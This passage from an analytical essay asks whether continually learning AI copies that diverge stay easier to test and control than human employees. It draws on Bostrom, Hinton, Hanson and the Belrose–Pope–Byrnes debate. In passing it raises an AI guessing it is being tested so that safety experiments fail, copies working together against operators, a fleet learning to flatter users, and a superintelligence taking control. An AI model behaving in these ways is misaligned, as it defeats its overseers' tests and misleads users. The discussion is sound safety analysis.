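But a power company supplies the same current to everyone and has no part in how a household's wiring changes. The developer of a learning model designs the rule for how the model changes, and may also run the copy on its own servers and decide which past states to save. With the accounting agent described earlier, the update rule may have been as much to blame as the manager's complaints. Barez notes that liability rules assume someone can point to a decision a person made, which is difficult when the original training and later learning combine to cause harm.

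Matthan's division works best when a customer trains its own copy on its own computers. It works less well when copies pool what they learn, because a law firm could then be strictly liable for something its copy had learned from another customer's. Even with separate copies, the firm could not easily check whether its copy's guardrails were still intact. A court would need the released checkpoint, the saved states and the logs to decide whether the developer had met its obligations. If the developer hosted the copy, it would hold all of that evidence.

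## Does divergence make AI systems as hard to study as people?

A bank can vet an accountant thoroughly and find, ten years later, that it employs a rather different person. An AI accountant that learns on the job could change too, so it seems natural to expect the same difficulties with both. Some writers on AI think such comparisons are misleading, because nobody can copy an accountant. Their argument rests on three premises about AI systems:

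- Transfer: what testers learn about one copy is also true of the others.
- Parallel testing: experimenters can put many copies of one system into different situations at the same time.
- Restoration: experimenters can return a copy to an earlier state, which removes the effects of an experiment or a bad lesson.

All three of these are true of frozen models and none is true of people, so lessons from managing people should carry over poorly to AI. Transfer depends on copy uniformity, which is lost when copies learn separately. Parallel testing and restoration need only copyability, the ability to duplicate the complete state of a single instance. Anyone with access to an instance's weights and memory can duplicate it as easily after a year of learning as when it was new.

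### Where the argument comes from

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists advantages that digital minds would have over biological ones. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book's third chapter, people could edit such minds easily, duplicate them as often as they liked and, with some designs, let them share memories. Duplicates would also have closely matching goals. Bostrom was explaining how digital minds could surpass ours, not how people might study them. Duplication requires only that a mind can be copied, while matching goals also require the copies to remain alike.

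Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, relies more heavily on uniformity. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), he describes thousands of identical agents that study different data and pool what they learn by averaging their weight changes. He thinks this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. Averaging works well when the agents all start from the same weights and return to shared weights after each round. In the merging experiment described earlier, combining eight separately trained updates lost nearly everything the model had learned from them. Copies whose weights have diverged widely may have to learn by imitating each other's outputs, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process". This would still be faster than human teaching, because one copy could answer millions of another's questions overnight.

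In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) describes a society of "ems", software emulations of particular human brains. An em thinks like the person whose brain it emulates, so lessons about people should apply to it, but unlike a person, it can be copied. Each copy starts with the same memories and habits, then has its own experiences. Hanson estimates that ems could afford to save archive copies at least every five minutes of experienced time, and he expects archives to help courts establish what an em knew and intended. An archive from the day of a crime would let a court question the em as it was then, which is impossible with a human defendant. The archive would remain useful however much the em had since come to differ from its copies.

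In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope used copying to argue for optimism about safety and put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. In a passage quoted in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023), they argue that researchers can run large numbers of experiments on an AI and reset its memories each time, which makes the experiments reproducible and stops the AI from adapting to the researchers. Psychologists can't do this with people. The argument relies on testing copies in parallel and restoring them to an earlier state. Whether the results hold for other copies matters only when researchers apply them to those copies.

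Hinton is less reassured, and writes that people would be unlikely to stop a digital superintelligence if it ever wanted to take control. Both views could be right, because copying makes an AI easier to study but also helps it learn faster and spread.

### An AI that reads the newspaper

Byrnes objects that Belrose and Pope's argument doesn't apply to the kind of AI he expects, which would learn continually, as people do. Reading the morning newspaper would change such a system's weights, and the results of all earlier experiments on it would then be open to question.

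Belrose replied in a comment on Byrnes's essay that researchers could include learning in their experiments by letting the AI learn in different environments and watching what happened. They could also cut its reasoning short, make it explain itself in ordinary language, or roll it back to an earlier state.

Byrnes is right that yesterday's results may not describe today's system, but researchers can duplicate today's system and experiment on the duplicates. Suppose they want to know whether complaints about delays make an accounting agent hasty. They could form pairs of similar agents and expose one member of each pair to complaints. If the complaints had no effect, the difference between the two members' scores would have a variance of

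2σ²(1 − *r*),

where σ is the standard deviation of individual scores and *r* is the correlation within pairs. For unrelated agents, *r* is 0. At *r* = 0.9, the researchers need only a tenth as many pairs for the same precision. Two duplicates of one instance, made just before the experiment, start with exactly the same tendency to be hasty. Apart from the randomness of sampling, any difference between them must come from the complaints.

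In 1931, the statistician William Gosset similarly argued that a Scottish trial of school milk with 20,000 children would have given more reliable results if it had used 50 pairs of identical twins instead. The accounting agent's duplicates only need to match each other, so the method works however far the agent has drifted from other copies.

The experiment would show how complaints affect this agent, but not how they affect others. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, an essay on Gwern.net, describes the same problem in an imaginary world of human clones. Science there would be cheap and easy, but its results might not hold for anyone outside the group studied. A cancer cure might work only "in Mikes", one group of clones, just as a cure in our world might work only in mice. Similarly, researchers can make as many duplicates of a diverged AI copy as they like, but they still have to study other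 copies to learn whether the results apply to them.

Belrose also argued that any instability from continual learning would damage an AI's abilities as well as its alignment, meaning how well its aims match what people want. A critic would therefore have to show that alignment suffers more, and in ways that tests would miss. The SEABench results described earlier support the first point, since the agents became more capable but less safe as they learned. But ordinary tests revealed the failures, so the results do not show that tests would miss such damage.

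Other critics doubt that experiments can reveal everything that matters, even with frozen models. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* argues that researchers could not trick a sufficiently clever AI into mistaking a simulation for a real chance to take over. Resetting its memory stops it from remembering previous tests, but it could still guess that it is being tested. Hanson likewise expects ems in unusual situations to suspect that they are in a simulation and to be especially loyal as a result. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* points out that having a model's weights is far from understanding them. These are good reasons to doubt that AI is easy to control, but they apply whether or not copies diverge.

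Other factors could also prevent people from copying an AI. Hinton describes low-power analog computers whose learning uses the quirks of a particular piece of hardware. When that hardware fails, what it learned is lost. Nobody could duplicate or restore an AI that ran on such a machine, even if it never changed after release. The law could also restrict copying, and some of Hanson's ems can veto it.

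### Twins raised apart

The closest human equivalent to diverged copies is a pair of identical twins raised in different homes. For IQ, the correlation between such twins is roughly 0.7. If one twin scores 130, on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the best estimate for the other is

100 + 0.7 × 30 = 121.

The standard deviation of the error is 15 × √(1 − 0.7²), or about 10.7 points, so the second twin has a 95% chance of scoring between about 100 and 142. This estimate is better than one for a stranger, but still too imprecise for most decisions about the second twin.

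Testers can learn much more about a fleet of copies as a group than about any single untested copy. Suppose they measure how often 1,000 randomly chosen copies refuse harmful requests, and find an average of 80% with a standard deviation of 5 points between copies. They know the fleet's average to within about 0.3 points, but an untested copy's rate could easily be anywhere from 70% to 90%.

Copies start with more in common than twins because they share the model's basic structure and everything it learned before release. Hanson expects ems to trust their copies more than people trust identical twins, although he also expects newly copied teams to develop distinct cultures quickly. He leaves open whether an em's identity fades gradually or changes abruptly as its copies diverge. A similar question matters for testing, because evaluators can set expiry dates for results that become less reliable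 gradually, but an abrupt change could make even a recent result useless.

Older copies may show what will happen to younger ones. Hanson suggests that ems will learn what their own lives will be like by watching older copies in the same jobs. An operator could do the same with AI copies. In April, copies that started work in January would give some idea of how copies that started in March will behave in June. *Help Me Imagine*, a post on Hanson's blog, suggests that people with copies might coordinate their meals and films to make each other's experiences more relevant. But it adds that an exact copy doing the same things might have nothing new to teach.

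AI copies are easier to study than twins because researchers can record and repeat a copy's learning history. They can't raise twins a second time or choose their homes. If adoption agencies place both twins in similar families, some of the resemblance that seems to come from genes will come from upbringing. With AI copies, researchers can assign histories at random or swap them. Suppose one accounting agent became hasty in March and another did not. Researchers could restore a duplicate of the careful agent from March 1 and give it the hasty agent's March records. If the duplicate also became hasty, those experiences were enough to cause the change. If it stayed careful, something in the first agent's earlier state probably mattered too. The test is imperfect because the records contain people's reactions to the first agent's actions rather than the duplicate's.

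Researchers can also investigate changes that begin with a copy's own reasoning. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that an agent might notice a conflict between two of its goals, such as being helpful and being honest, and decide that one should always come first. A model without lasting memory loses that conclusion when the session ends, but a learning copy could keep it and act on it for months. Researchers could restore the copy's state from before it reached the conclusion and run 100 duplicates, which they can't do with a person. If 95 of them reached the same conclusion, the copy's earlier state made it likely, but if only three did, chance probably played a large part.

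In some ways, however, people may be more predictable than learning copies. Byrnes argues that most people turn out reasonably kind mainly because evolution gave them innate drives, such as those behind compassion, and less because of their upbringing. Those drives continue to influence people as their jobs and opinions change. An AI may have no equivalent, and Byrnes says nobody knows how to write the human drives as code. Experience with employees could therefore make us too confident that a copy will stay within familiar limits.

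A workplace could also teach a copy bad habits, as it can with people. The forum post notes that people paid by the hour can become less honest about how they spend their time, while people in sales can become better at manipulation. Before release, a developer can remove training environments that reward such behaviour, but it usually has much less control over the workplaces where customers' copies continue to learn. Copying can help researchers discover these effects, but it doesn't give the developer control over the workplace.

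### Flaws that every copy shares

Uniformity is a serious risk because a flaw in one copy is a flaw in all of them, just as one disease can destroy a whole field of genetically identical potatoes. Researchers call many organisations' reliance on the same model "algorithmic monoculture". Suppose ten employers each use a model that wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If they all use the same model in the same way, every employer rejects the same 10%. If the models' mistakes are independent, only one good applicant in ten billion is rejected by all ten.

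Uniformity also makes copies less useful for checking each other. Suppose three copies vote on whether to approve a payment, and each makes a mistake 10% of the time. The majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but still 10% of the time if they always make the same mistakes.

Copies that learn separately may gain little of this independence, because they all inherit the checkpoint's flaws. The table shows how often the majority would be wrong in four invented cases. In the last case, learning corrects none of the inherited mistakes and adds new, independent ones in 5% of the remaining decisions.

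| The three copies' mistakes | One copy is wrong | The majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 10% | 10% |
| Independent | 10% | 2.8% |
| Half inherited, half independent | 10% | 5.8% |
| All inherited, plus new independent ones | 14.5% | 10.7% |

In the last case, the diverged copies do slightly worse than identical ones even when they vote. New mistakes may not be independent either. If a million users all prefer agreement, a million copies could separately learn to flatter them. The operator would then have a fault throughout the fleet, with no single set of weights in which to study or correct it.

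Using several models from different developers would probably reduce shared failures more reliably than letting copies of one model diverge. For example, an organisation could divide its work among five frozen models and run 3,000 trials on each, so it would need only 15,000 trials to cover every copy. The models might still share some flaws, particularly if their developers trained them on similar data, but each model's test results would apply to all its copies.

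Divergence may be most useful during training. Hanson expects employers to want ems whose productivity is consistent at work but varies widely in training, because employers can train many copies, choose the best, and duplicate it. If 100 trainees' results follow a normal distribution, the best will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. A developer could do the same with AI copies before release, test the best one thoroughly, and deploy identical copies of it. The developer would need to choose carefully, because the copy with the highest score may just be the best at pleasing the graders.

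Divergence could also make it harder for copies to work together against their operators. Bostrom's point about matching goals implies that if one copy has a harmful aim, all its duplicates have it too, at least at first. Separate learning might weaken that agreement. But Hanson expects the copies of one em to remain close allies despite their separate lives, so moderate divergence may provide little protection.

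### Correcting faults as they appear

Learning can make some faults easier to correct. Suppose an agent misreads the dates on a client's invoices because the client writes the day before the month. A frozen model without memory will repeat the mistake until someone changes its instructions or the developer releases a better version. A copy that learns could be corrected the same day. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that quick retraining could also help when an agent behaves badly in a situation its developers did not foresee.

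Per-instance learning corrects one copy without correcting the others, so it is best for local faults, such as a misunderstanding about one client. Notes can correct many of these without changing the weights. Faults that every copy shares are easier to correct when the copies are uniform.

Memory could also help an AI explain its actions. Developers sometimes train models to confess to bad behaviour, but according to the forum post, a model may no longer have access to the reasoning behind an earlier action when asked about it. OpenAI, for example, removes that reasoning from the model's context after it answers. An honest agent with a detailed memory of its past actions could give a fuller account. Investigators could compare the account with the logs and then rerun the event, which they can't do with a human witness.

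What an agent chooses to remember may also reveal something about its values. A commenter on the post suggests that this would be a richer signal than the agent's answers, and harder to fake. The idea is plausible but untested, and a monitor can read the memories easily only if the agent stores them as text. An agent with fixed weights could provide the same evidence by writing notes, so this is an argument for lasting memory rather than for weight divergence.

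### How much of the argument remains

If weight changes last only for a session, the argument is almost as strong as it is for frozen models. Each new session begins with the tested weights, so test results can fail to apply only while a copy is working. Hanson's ems rely heavily on a similar arrangement, creating temporary copies called "spurs" at the start of the workday that end or retire when it is over. Using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three but gives up the chance to learn from their work. AI operators would face the same trade-off, and would need sessions short enough that a copy could not change much before its weights were reset.

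When every copy receives the same updates, findings about one copy still apply to the others, but they can't be assumed to apply to later versions. Comparisons with people are a useful warning that a good record may become outdated, but they make rechecking seem harder than it is, because testing one copy of the new version covers them all.

Per-instance updates most weaken the argument that AI systems are easier to study than people, because testing one copy then gives only limited evidence about another. An operator with a million such copies has some of the same problems as an employer with a million staff. Unlike the employer, the operator can still duplicate any copy, test the duplicates in a thousand situations, and restore the original to last month's state. A diverged copy is therefore much easier to study than a person, though a large group of diverged copies could be nearly as hard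 to vet as a workforce.

Even that advantage depends on saved states and access to the copy. If the copy is on a customer's own computer and the customer refuses access, investigators can't duplicate it. They would then have to rely on interviews, records and observed behaviour, as they do with people, but they would have far less experience of how such a mind changes.
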